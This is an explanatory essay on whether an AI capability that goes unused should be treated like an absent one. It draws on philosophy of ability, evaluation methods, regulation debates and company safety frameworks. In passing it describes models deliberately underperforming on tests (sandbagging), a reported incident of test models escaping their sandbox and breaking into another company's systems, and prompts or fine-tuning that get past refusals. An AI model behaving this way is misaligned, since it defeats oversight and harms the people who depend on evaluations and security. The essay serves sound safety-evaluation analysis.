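# Should an AI capability that goes unused be treated like one that is absent?

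## What it means for an AI system to have a capability and not use it

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a contract, finding a flaw in a program or recognising a dangerous combination of medicines. Developers and governments test for capabilities to judge what help a system will give and what damage it could do. But a record of a system's behaviour covers only what the system did. If a behaviour never appears in the record, the system may have the capability and not use it, or it may lack the capability.

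Suppose two AI assistants answer customers' questions for an online pharmacy. A customer writes that she takes carbamazepine for epilepsy and asks how to start the contraceptive pill her doctor has prescribed. Carbamazepine speeds up the breakdown of the hormones in the pill, so the pill may fail, and carbamazepine can also harm a developing fetus. Both assistants give her the same bad advice, explaining on which day to take the first tablet without mentioning the interaction. Later, a pharmacist asks each assistant directly whether carbamazepine affects the pill. One says yes and explains why, while the other says no because its training covered many other interactions but not this one.

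Suppose a user asks two language models for a program that breaks into a hospital's network. The first could write it but declines. The second writes several pages of code that does nothing, because that is the best it can do. The hospital is unharmed in both cases. Here it is good that the first model leaves its capability unused, whereas in the pharmacy example the non-use is the fault.

The pharmacy is invented, but real models also make this kind of mistake. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists what leading models did and left out in conversations with patients. None of six models handled the interaction between carbamazepine and contraception, and only one passed an item on giving a critical drug interaction warning. The scores don't show which of the two assistants the models resemble.

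In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) used an openly available OpenAI model to review the records of 277 patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician graded every review. The system flagged every patient who had a problem, but it identified all the issues and the right remedy for only 46.9% of patients. Errors of contextual reasoning outnumbered factual errors by about six to one, so the model's pharmacology was mostly sound. But adjusting a standard guideline to one frail patient is also a capability, and the model may have lacked it, so these errors don't necessarily show that it left a capability unused.

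The *model* is the trained network, a fixed set of numbers that turns input text into scores for the next piece of text. A *deployment* is a model put to a particular use, together with its instructions, tools, filters and users. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on a comparatively small set of examples. *Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools or a little further training to draw out a capability the model already has.

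A claim about what a model can do may not hold for the system in which it is deployed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and stores its notes. The agent can have a capability that the model alone lacks. The paper's example is the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which coordination failed without added steps for reasoning and checking, but play was reasonable with them.

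*Propensity* is how likely a system is to do something it can do, in given circumstances. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts what a system can do with what it *tends* to do, and notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI treats propensities as worth considering alongside capabilities. More capability normally means more success, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore models success as depending on whether a propensity falls within a certain range. On a task that calls for moderate risk, for example, a system can fail by being too cautious or too reckless.

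### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the classic version of this distinction in 1965, between *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and *performance*, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long English sentence still knows English grammar.

van Duijn and colleagues carry the idea over to language models: one success does not establish a capacity, and one failure does not disprove it. A child may fail a psychological test because the wording of the question confuses her. Likewise, a model that cannot answer in the format a test demands may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses a well-known embarrassment, the models that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three chunks ("str", "aw", "berry") with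 no direct access to the letters, so its failure is closer to poor eyesight than to an inability to count.

A model can also score well without being competent. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), strong models did reasonably well on ordering problems of limited complexity but failed the paper's condition for competence across the whole family of problems. A higher score may just mean that a model succeeds on a wider range of problems.

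Some linguists doubt that the distinction applies to these systems at all. People stumble over sentences with clauses nested inside clauses but do better with more time or a pencil, which suggests that they have the knowledge but run short of memory. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) sees no reason to think that more time or working memory would change what current models do with such sentences. That may be right about nested clauses, but it looks too strong as a general claim, since prompting a model to write out intermediate steps improves its results on many tasks. The pharmacy example requires only that the same model succeeds under some conditions and fails under others, which is a much weaker assumption than Chomsky's theory of the mind.

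A storytelling experiment shows the gap between what models can write and what they usually write. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) collected 300 ordinary outputs across ten task scenarios and found no solutions that break with normal cause and effect, such as divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. This puts the true rate at no more than about 1.2%. When asked directly for such solutions in 90 further trials, the models could supply them. The follow-up was exploratory, and few people doubted that language models can write about miracles, but the 300 ordinary outputs alone could not have shown this ability.

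Inability is harder to hide than ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a model cannot tell two inputs apart, and no single answer is right for both, it must get at least one of them wrong. For example, an assistant that processes carbamazepine exactly as it processes paracetamol will either miss a real danger or raise a false alarm, and a test with both drugs will reveal the error. But a wrong answer does not prove that the model cannot tell the drugs apart, because it may be able to and still not use the difference.

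### General and specific ability

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. When she is at the service line with a racquet and ball, she has the *specific* ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. She loses this specific ability when she is miles from any court without a racquet, but she keeps the *general* ability, which someone who never learned tennis lacks even at the service line.

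General abilities can be broad or narrow. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, imagines people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only to music. Margot can do it to any music, while Marvin needs one particular song. Both still have the ability in a silent room, though neither can use it there. A model that writes working attack code only after one particular prompt is like Marvin. It would be a mistake to say that the model can't write such code, but a safety team would also want to know that it does so only after that prompt.

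The informed pharmacy assistant has the general ability to identify the interaction. It also seems to have had everything it needed to do so in this conversation, since the customer named both drugs. In that respect it resembles the player at the service line who doesn't serve. If the pharmacy's instructions had forbidden any talk of interactions, it would resemble the player without a racquet.

### What "it could if it tried" means for a model

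The traditional account of what it means to have an ability, even one that isn't being used, is the *conditional analysis*, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore. Under this analysis, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This works fairly well for a tennis player who is far from a court, provided that "if she tried" is taken to include her having a racquet.

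The view that having an ability means succeeding if you try also has well-known gaps. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, repeats J. L. Austin's case of a good golfer who tries to sink a putt and misses because a gust of wind carries the ball away. He still had the ability to sink it. The opposite problem arises with a person whose aversion stops her from ever trying, since she might succeed if she tried but arguably lacks the ability.

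Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, rebuilt the conditional analysis for AI. They began with the simplest evaluation, asking the model once and seeing if it succeeds. One success could be luck, since a program that prints random words will eventually print a correct proof. Asking many times under fixed conditions addresses luck but confuses performance with competence, since a different prompt might have worked. In their view, practitioners therefore use a looser idea, that a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under *some* set of conditions.

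Harding and Sharadin thought it too generous to credit a model with a capability whenever it succeeds reliably, because it can succeed by doing something else. One language model scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking how many words the sentences shared. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples where that shortcut gave the wrong answer.

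So they added a condition about what the output is aimed at. A model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which the following holds reliably across test questions: if being directed at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, then the model succeeds. Write B for the background conditions (the prompt, the sampling method, any filters) and q for a question, and the definition becomes:

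there is a B such that, reliably across q: Try(q, B) → Succeed(q, B)

The account uses "try" as a convenient label and does not require a model to have intentions. Harding and Sharadin assume that present models are not agents, so they need a test for trying that an outside observer can apply, and they demonstrate one on a sum.

Ask a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. Now tell it to output 57 whatever the question is, and then ask for the sum. Again it answers 57. Or tell it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and suppose that it happens to pick 57. All three answers are correct, but only the plain question produced addition. The test has two parts:

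- Change something that matters to the task, such as 23 to 24. The output should change.
- Change something that doesn't matter, such as "23 + 34" to "the sum of 23 and 34". The output should stay the same.

The model told to say 57 fails the first part of the test because it still says 57 when the numbers change. The random picker fails the second part because rewording the question can change its answer. A model can pass without adding correctly. If it answers 56, changes to 57 when 23 becomes 24, and gives the same answer when the question is reworded, it is trying to add and getting it wrong.

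An evaluator who follows this procedure discards the outputs that were not attempts and counts successes among the rest, under several sets of conditions. In the hacking example, the evaluator discards one model's refusals, which are not evidence that it lacks the ability, and counts the other model's pages of useless code as failed attempts.

In the pharmacy example too, when the customer's message mentions paracetamol instead of carbamazepine, both assistants still give the same advice about the first tablet, so neither was checking for interactions. When the pharmacist asks directly, both do check. The informed assistant finds the interaction, and the uninformed one misses it, although it does warn about interactions it has learned.

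The account has weak points, some of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. If a model almost never tries, very few outputs remain after the sorting, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution about claims based on so few. Evaluators cannot always tell from behaviour alone what an output was directed at, so they may have to look inside the network. What counts as "reliably" also varies, and for something like hate speech, a single success may be enough to worry about.

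Vetter's criticism of the older theories suggests a further problem. People exercise some abilities without trying, as when a cyclist keeps her balance on a wet road, and some abilities work best, or only, that way. A good pharmacist notices a bad drug combination without looking for one. Naming an interaction when asked and noticing it unprompted may therefore be separate capabilities. The informed assistant has shown only the first, which is the one the pharmacist tested.

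Even so, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the definition as its philosophical account of what a capability is. The definition gives a useful vocabulary if it is restricted to *workable* conditions, meaning conditions that somebody could actually arrange. A system then has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed when its output was directed at the task, under some workable set of conditions. The capability is absent if no such set exists, and unused if the system has it but does not apply it in a given deployment.

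### Masks and finks

Austin's gust of wind belongs to a family of cases that philosophers first studied in objects. A crystal glass is fragile, which roughly means that it would break if something struck it. If the glass were packed in styrofoam, it would survive the blow but still be fragile. The packaging is called a *mask* because it stops the fragility from showing without removing it. Philosophers use the term *fink* for a case where the blow that would reveal the fragility also removes it, as with a glass that is fragile as it sits on the table but would turn to steel just before impact.

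Harding and Sharadin apply the idea of a mask to content filters, the separate programs that screen a commercial model's output before the user sees it. Real filters miss some harmful outputs, but suppose one stopped every harmful output of a certain kind. The model and filter together would then lack the ability to produce that harm. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model itself would keep its general ability, just as a glass stays fragile inside its packaging. The system would lose only its *deployment-specific* ability, meaning what it can do as set up in that deployment.

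It is fair to object that "the model can still do it" is an odd thing to tell a user who will never get the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection about people from the philosopher Randolph Clarke. If something outside my control would stop me whenever I tried to act, then in an ordinary sense I am unable to act, whatever capacities I have. Both descriptions fit a filtered model, since the model has the capability but is deployed in a way that keeps the output from users. A good deal of argument about AI safety comes from some people talking about the model while others are talking about the deployment.

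Finks could also occur in AI services. A service that switched to a weaker model as soon as a request touched on hacking would work like the glass that turns to steel. The reverse case, in which the test itself produces the ability, is more awkward for testers. Vetter describes the philosopher David Lewis's example of a dead wire that would become live as soon as a conductor touched it. The wire does not conduct electricity now, but anyone who tests it will find that it does. An assistant with a search tool can work the same way. It may have no information about carbamazepine until the pharmacist's question triggers a search. Its correct answer then shows what the whole system can look up, rather than what information the model already had when it was advising the customer.

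### Why a capability goes unused

"Unused" covers several situations, and they have rather different causes.

- Nobody asks. A model that could write attack code may spend its whole working life summarising meetings.
- The setup blocks it. A filter can do this, and so can plain instructions. *OffTopicEval* (2025) includes instructions for a patient-support assistant that forbid it to diagnose conditions or recommend medicines, whatever the underlying model knows about either.
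- The model declines. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries, leaving its chance of success when it does try about the same. They admit that perfect refusal training would be a hard case for their account.
- The model fails to bring its knowledge to bear. Nothing forbids the useful answer and the model does not refuse, but the knowledge plays no part in the output. The informed pharmacy assistant belongs here.
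- The model withholds the capability deliberately, for example by scoring badly on a test when a good score would lead its developers to restrict it. "Deliberately" can be as thin as "trying" was above: underperforming is what best explains the output.

Failure to apply knowledge is the hardest of these to recognise from outside, because it looks like ignorance. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes conversations in which a patient revealed medical facts only when the model asked for them. In all six runs about calf pain, the models uncovered a long car journey, a risk factor for blood clots. In the runs about vomiting, where the patient had diabetes and had skipped her insulin, the models uncovered the diabetes in one of three runs, and in none of three when they had extra instructions. Six runs of each kind is a very small sample, but the models could clearly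 ask searching questions about a patient's background, and it would be surprising if they had never learned that vomiting is dangerous for a diabetic who has stopped taking insulin.

A capability can be absent in fewer ways than it can go unused. The system may never have learned it, like the uninformed assistant, or somebody may have removed it. In the strict sense, *removal* leaves the model as it would have been if it had never acquired the capability. *Suppression* only keeps the capability from showing in the output. The model still has it, so a suppressed capability is unused, even if its developer says it is gone.

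Whether a capability is harmful or useful is a separate matter from whether it is unused or absent, which gives four cases to compare:

| | Unused | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Useful capability | The assistant knows the interaction and does not warn the customer | The assistant never learned the interaction |
| Harmful capability | The model could write the attack and declines | The model tries to write the attack and cannot |

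## The view that only behaviour in the deployment counts

There is a simple argument for treating unused and absent capabilities alike:

1. What justifies an intervention is its effect on outcomes.
2. In this deployment, the system with the unused capability and the system without it produce the same outcomes.
3. So whatever intervention is right for one system is right for the other.

The pharmacy example makes this view look convincing. Neither assistant warns the customer, and if she becomes pregnant while taking carbamazepine, it doesn't help her that one of them could have named the interaction. The pharmacy has the same reason to act in both cases. It can take the assistant offline, have a pharmacist read the answers before they go out, or run each customer's medicines through an ordinary interaction database, and any of these would work in either case.

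The same reasoning applies to the two models asked to write an attack on the hospital's network, since the hospital is unharmed either way. Anyone who wants to restrict only the model that could write the attack has to explain what harm the restriction would prevent.

The view is also attractive in practice because missed warnings are fairly easy to count, whereas finding out what a model could do under other conditions takes a lot of work.

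### Equal outcomes before and after an intervention

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because two systems that produce the same outcomes now may respond very differently to the same intervention.

Suppose 100 customers a year ask about the pill while taking carbamazepine, and neither assistant warns any of them. The pharmacy then adds an instruction to check every message for drug interactions. The informed assistant might now warn 90 customers, while the uninformed one still warns nobody and may tell some of them that it checked and found no problem. If the pharmacy instead pays a pharmacist to read the answers, she might catch 95 of the 100 mistakes, whichever assistant made them.

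Write Y(s, i) for the outcome that system s produces under intervention i, with i = 0 for no intervention. The argument assumes that

Y(informed, 0) = Y(uninformed, 0)

but its conclusion needs

Y(informed, i) = Y(uninformed, i)

for whichever intervention the pharmacy is considering. That is plausible for measures that act outside the model, such as the pharmacist or the database. It often fails for measures that work through the model, such as new instructions or further training. The argument therefore supports equal treatment only for the outside measures. That is still a useful result, because many critics of current AI safety policy want exactly those measures.

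### Safety and context

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known case for looking outside the model. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should be placed mainly where the attack arrives, as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are.

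A scanner of that kind works the same way whatever the model behind the email can do. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that capabilities are irrelevant. They make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, which they think developers should train models to refuse. They also want to keep *red teaming*, in which testers try to get harmful results from a model, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Such a warning is about capabilities that attackers haven't used yet, and these give defenders a reason to prepare that they wouldn't have if the model lacked them.

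Their essay is mainly about misuse. It leaves aside people who rely too heavily on flawed medical advice, and says studying models makes sense for understanding that kind of harm. So they don't apply their argument to the pharmacy case, where equal treatment looks most natural.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their view, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

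Narayanan and Kapoor's later work still emphasises context. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a tool for predicting sepsis that did far worse in hospitals than in validation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for a broad range of defences, of which alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) is only one. They want society's resilience to become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available.

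Yet Kapoor and colleagues also plan frequent tests of the upper limits of what AI agents can do, including whether they can do open-ended AI research. Someone who thought only behaviour in a deployment counted would have little use for those tests.

### Regulating what people do with AI

In law, the corresponding idea is *use-based regulation*, in which rules apply to how people use AI, not how developers build it. In 2023 Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral objected to European plans to regulate general-purpose models, in a statement posted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Mensch argued that governments ban malicious software but don't regulate the C programming language, even though people could use it to write such software. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, makes the same point about hammers. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a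 hammer, but it has no special regime for making hammers.

Mistral sells models, and Perault's employer, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups, so both have a commercial interest in light rules for developers. That doesn't make the argument wrong. A bigger problem is that governments control some tools, such as explosives, because of what they could do. The hammer analogy works only if AI models are more like hammers than explosives, which depends on their capabilities.

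Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded several AI and data companies, comes closest to making the full argument. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) points out that everyone is capable of crime, yet the law punishes people only after they commit one. He holds that a system's behaviour in practice matters most, and that no test before release could cover every task, tool and setting. He would have independent assessors monitor systems in use, with stricter requirements for systems with more impact and autonomy. Companies that monitored in good faith and fixed problems quickly would get legal protection.

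But Stoica keeps testing and certification before release as a baseline. He draws comparisons with driving and medicine, where people have to show they are qualified before they start, and a driving test is a test of capability. Prison is also an extreme example of a precaution. Employers commonly run background checks on people whose jobs would let them do serious damage, and few people find that absurd.

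Others hold only part of this view. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, consider hard guarantees from the technology practically impossible, and want laws and company monitoring to target its uses and their consequences. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, considers managing risk in the industries that apply AI as important as managing the risks of the most advanced models, which implies that those models' capabilities still matter. Use-based regulation is also less radical than it may sound, since ICLE's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* found that most state legislative activity on AI in the US does not regulate how AI systems are built.

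Rules on use also have problems. Jérémie Harris told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that nobody can count all the uses of a general-purpose model, so regulators who address them one at a time can't keep up. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that such rules can burden developers as much as rules on models do, because compliance costs discourage customers from adopting AI.

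### The critique of capability thresholds

Some developers and governments set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) criticise this practice on the basis of traditional safety engineering. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type, and there is no test for a generic vehicle. Similarly, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. On this view, a general score for what a model can do cannot replace a safety case.

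Safety engineers also decide in advance how much failure is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West give a standard scale whose loosest level allows a safety system to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and whose strictest allows 0.001% to 0.01%. Both pharmacy assistants miss the carbamazepine interaction every time, so as safeguards against it they would not meet even the loosest level. An engineer applying the scale wouldn't need to know which of them had the information.

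Khlaaf and Myers West want stricter standards than the AI companies propose, although their argument sounds like the one from equal outcomes. They also argue that using models trained for general tasks in specialised military jobs adds failure modes that engineers have to allow for. A general-purpose model with many unused abilities can therefore go wrong in more ways than a narrow one, even if the two have behaved identically so far, and this is a reason to treat them differently.

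Thresholds based on computing power are also weak because they measure capability only indirectly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 mathematical operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type also do better when they get more computing time to answer a question, and a limit on training doesn't count that time.

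Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules for the large companies developing the most advanced AI to be in place before harm occurs, partly so that governments learn about dangerous properties early. They argue that these properties are likely to appear during training, when there is no deployment to observe.

The remaining criticism concerns what an attacker needs besides the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can supply some of an attacker's resources, such as information or computer code, but that the attacker may still lack materials, money or a laboratory.

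The biological evidence is consistent with this. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A model's ability to write the protocol may therefore make no practical difference to a novice without a laboratory, but it could be decisive for a well-equipped group that is missing only the protocol. CSIS treats hacking as an exception because a model with a computer and a network connection can carry out most of the steps by itself.

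### When the deployment changes

The assumption of "the same outcomes" holds only while the setup, the users and the model stay as they are. If the pharmacy lets its own staff use the assistant for second opinions, only the informed one will give them the right answer about carbamazepine. If a new customer finds a prompt that gets past the first model's refusal to write attack code, the hospital is no longer equally safe from both models.

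Users can also change faster than a developer can follow. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* notes that ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of its release, and that they prompted it in ways its developers could not have thought of. Two researchers found that when they asked it to repeat the term "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined the word "distribute", a harmless behaviour that nobody had looked for.

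Sometimes the system itself changes the deployment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had exploited a flaw to escape their isolated environment and had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part. Models that lacked the capability to exploit the flaw would have stayed inside, but a record of their behaviour could have looked the same up to the moment of the escape.

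The argument depends on what "outcomes" means. If it means only what has happened so far, the first premise is hard to believe, since people accept that a precaution can be justified before the first accident. If it also includes what is likely to happen later, the first premise is reasonable, but the second is often false because the likely later outcomes differ between the two systems.

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before there is any record of how it behaves in public use. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A rule that considered only behaviour in public use would have given Anthropic no basis for deciding whether to release it.

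### Monitoring and reassessment

The best reply is that the operator can treat the two systems alike for now, keep watching, and reassess whenever something changes. Stoica's continuous assessment fits this reply, and CSIS also recommends reassessing models after material changes in their performance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a company hosts a model on its own computers, spotting misuse afterwards is much easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account, whereas the model has to evaluate each request as it comes.

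This view works well for a hosted model in a fixed role, such as the pharmacy assistant. The pharmacy can read the conversations, control the instructions, hold back a new version of the model until someone has tested it, and switch the assistant off. Restricting the possible outputs helps even more. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", whose safety doesn't depend on how clever the model is. The low stakes also matter, because a system that could output only "cancer" or "not cancer" could still do a lot of harm.

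Even in a fixed role, monitoring helps only if someone notices the problem in time. A missed drug interaction harms one customer at a time, so a weekly review could prevent most of the later cases. An attack on a hospital could be over before anyone read the log. Reassessment also requires distinguishing unused capabilities from absent ones, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Before the pharmacy offers its assistant to staff, it needs to find out whether the assistant has the information about carbamazepine.

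The reply fails for a model that anyone can download. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) classes monitoring and access control as deployment safeguards, separate from those that developers build into a model during training. Someone who runs a private copy controls the deployment and can drop the monitoring, rewrite the instructions or train the model further. The developer can't see this or recall the copies.

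*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which favours regulating use, accepts that the only way to ensure nobody misuses a general-purpose model is to prevent direct access and offer a tightly controlled service instead. Defences such as email scanners still work against downloaded models, although Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they place a great burden on the rest of society. But once a model can be downloaded, there is no single deployment in which to compare the two systems. To be treated alike, they would have to produce the same outcomes in every deployment, including those set up by people trying to get the attack code.

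## The view that a dangerous capability counts even when unused

Developers can't know what people will do with a model released for download, and even on their own servers they can't foresee every prompt. Many researchers and regulators therefore judge a model by the worst harm its capabilities could cause. On this view, developers should add safeguards once a model has a dangerous capability, even if no one has used that capability yet.

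To see the reasoning, write the chance of a particular harm as a product:

P(harm) = P(can) × P(does, if it can) × P(gets through, if it does)

P(can) is the chance that the model has the capability. P(does) is the chance that it applies the capability to the harmful task, and P(gets through) is the chance that the result causes damage despite filters, monitoring and the target's defences. If a model cannot write a working attack on the hospital, P(can) is zero, and so is the product of the three probabilities, whoever is using the model. A clean record is evidence mainly about P(does), and only under the conditions that produced the record.

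The conditions that keep a capability unused can change. A model that could write an attack but declines becomes dangerous if a prompt gets past its refusals. A thief may also copy its *weights*, the numbers that make up the network, and fine-tune the refusals away. The model may behave differently after further training, or in a situation unlike any in its tests.

The model whose attack code does nothing stays harmless through all of this, unless someone goes to the trouble of teaching it.

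Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns this reasoning into a procedure. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to lead to harm in one of those ways. It calls that set a *critical capability level*.

An AI's capabilities limit the harm it can do only when that harm takes skill. The uninformed pharmacy assistant endangers the customer because it *lacks* a capability, and no test for dangerous capabilities would flag it. People who hold this view are mostly thinking of weapons, hacking and loss of human control.

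### An inability argument, step by step

An *inability argument* is a case that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, whatever it or its users attempt. A developer who cites low scores on a hacking test as a reason to release a model is making one, usually without spelling it out. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, wrote out the steps for hacking:

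1. **Risk models.** Divide the overall risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one, the model helps someone without technical expertise to find and exploit a flaw in critical national infrastructure. Only the easiest scenarios need testing, because a model that can't manage those very likely can't manage the harder ones.
2. **Proxy tasks.** Choose safe stand-ins for the real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a specially prepared computer to find a hidden piece of text. Expert opinion or baseline experiments have to show that the exercises are fair stand-ins.
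3. **Test results.** Run the model on the exercises, or measure how much it helps people who attempt them. It does badly.
4. **Thorough testing.** Argue that the bad results show inability. The testers have to show that they drew out what the model could do, and that it was not *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

Testing only the easiest scenarios can mislead evaluators because it assumes that models and people find the same tasks hard. Models that miscounted the letters in "strawberry" could do tasks that people find much harder. If the proxy tasks are harder than the real attack, a model could fail them and still be able to break into the hospital.

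At the fourth step, testers can mistake an unused capability for an absent one. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee complained that companies were not testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. Only OpenAI had promised to, and its public reports didn't make clear whether it had. In a comment on the article, someone who had helped to start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled warning at the time that it would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning became an important part of it, which still wasn't the norm almost three years later. Even in thorough testing, no number of failures completely rules out a later success.

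The AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for systems whose capabilities are low enough, but warns that confidence should fall as results approach a threshold. Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous once it solves half the exercises. If the model solves 2%, the testers would have to be badly wrong about something for it to be dangerous. If it solves 45%, a slightly better prompt might raise it to half, or the threshold might be slightly too high. More capable models are also more likely to be able to sandbag.

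The institute therefore expects stronger systems to also need other arguments, such as that safeguards prevent misuse. Those arguments usually still include a claim that the model is unable to do something, because safeguards against malicious users are not enough if the model can cause the harm on its own initiative.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks and law

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and it committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Other developers adopted similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies, and GovAI credits such frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the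 European Union.

The current versions still define most thresholds by what a model could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Even if nobody has attempted such a weapon, the policy calls for safeguards once a model reaches this threshold, including filters on its output, checks on who gets exemptions from them, continual attempts to break the safeguards, and protection of the weights.

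OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is similar, and in May OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind states the underlying logic most plainly. It accepts a model that reaches none of its thresholds because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm, which is an inability argument. For models above a threshold, it separates *inherent* risk, the risk without safeguards, from *residual* risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A clean record can count in assessing residual risk, but it does not lower inherent risk.

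The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to meet binding obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code does list capabilities, propensities and affordances separately as sources of risk. An *affordance* is something that the model's setup or surroundings make possible. The lists contain:

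- 14 capabilities, including offensive hacking and evading human oversight;
- 10 propensities, including a tendency to use capabilities harmfully;
- 13 affordances and other sources, including access to tools, the way the developer releases the model, and how easily an attacker could remove its guardrails.

The three don't carry equal weight, though. Developers who sign the code must sort most risks into tiers defined by capabilities, and they may add propensities to the definitions. So a model that could help build a weapon can't go in the lowest tier just because it has behaved well. The code also requires a safety margin, partly because testers may not have found everything the model can do.

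In a few places, current rules depart from the principle that only having a capability matters. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI systems that could sabotage important work, covers only systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model that met this threshold when used inside an AI company might not meet it when used as a recipe assistant.

Rules can also depend on what other models can do. The European Commission's code waives its security commitment for any model less capable than one that people can already download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model when a more capable one is available for free.

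Google DeepMind defines one of its thresholds by use. A model reaches the company's first level for speeding up AI research if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates. Google DeepMind explains that other people may try much harder than its own testers to draw out most kinds of dangerous capability, but that it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. If the company's own researchers, who have every reason to use the capability, can't speed up their work much with a model, that is fairly good evidence that nobody else can. There is no comparable evidence for bioweapons, because the company isn't trying to build them.

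Anthropic's policy is also less definite than it was in 2023 about what must happen when a model reaches a capability threshold. Since version 3.0, published in February 2026, the policy has separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues, perhaps rightly, that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

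### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

When tests don't settle whether a model has a capability, some developers apply the safeguards anyway, saying they "cannot rule out" the capability.

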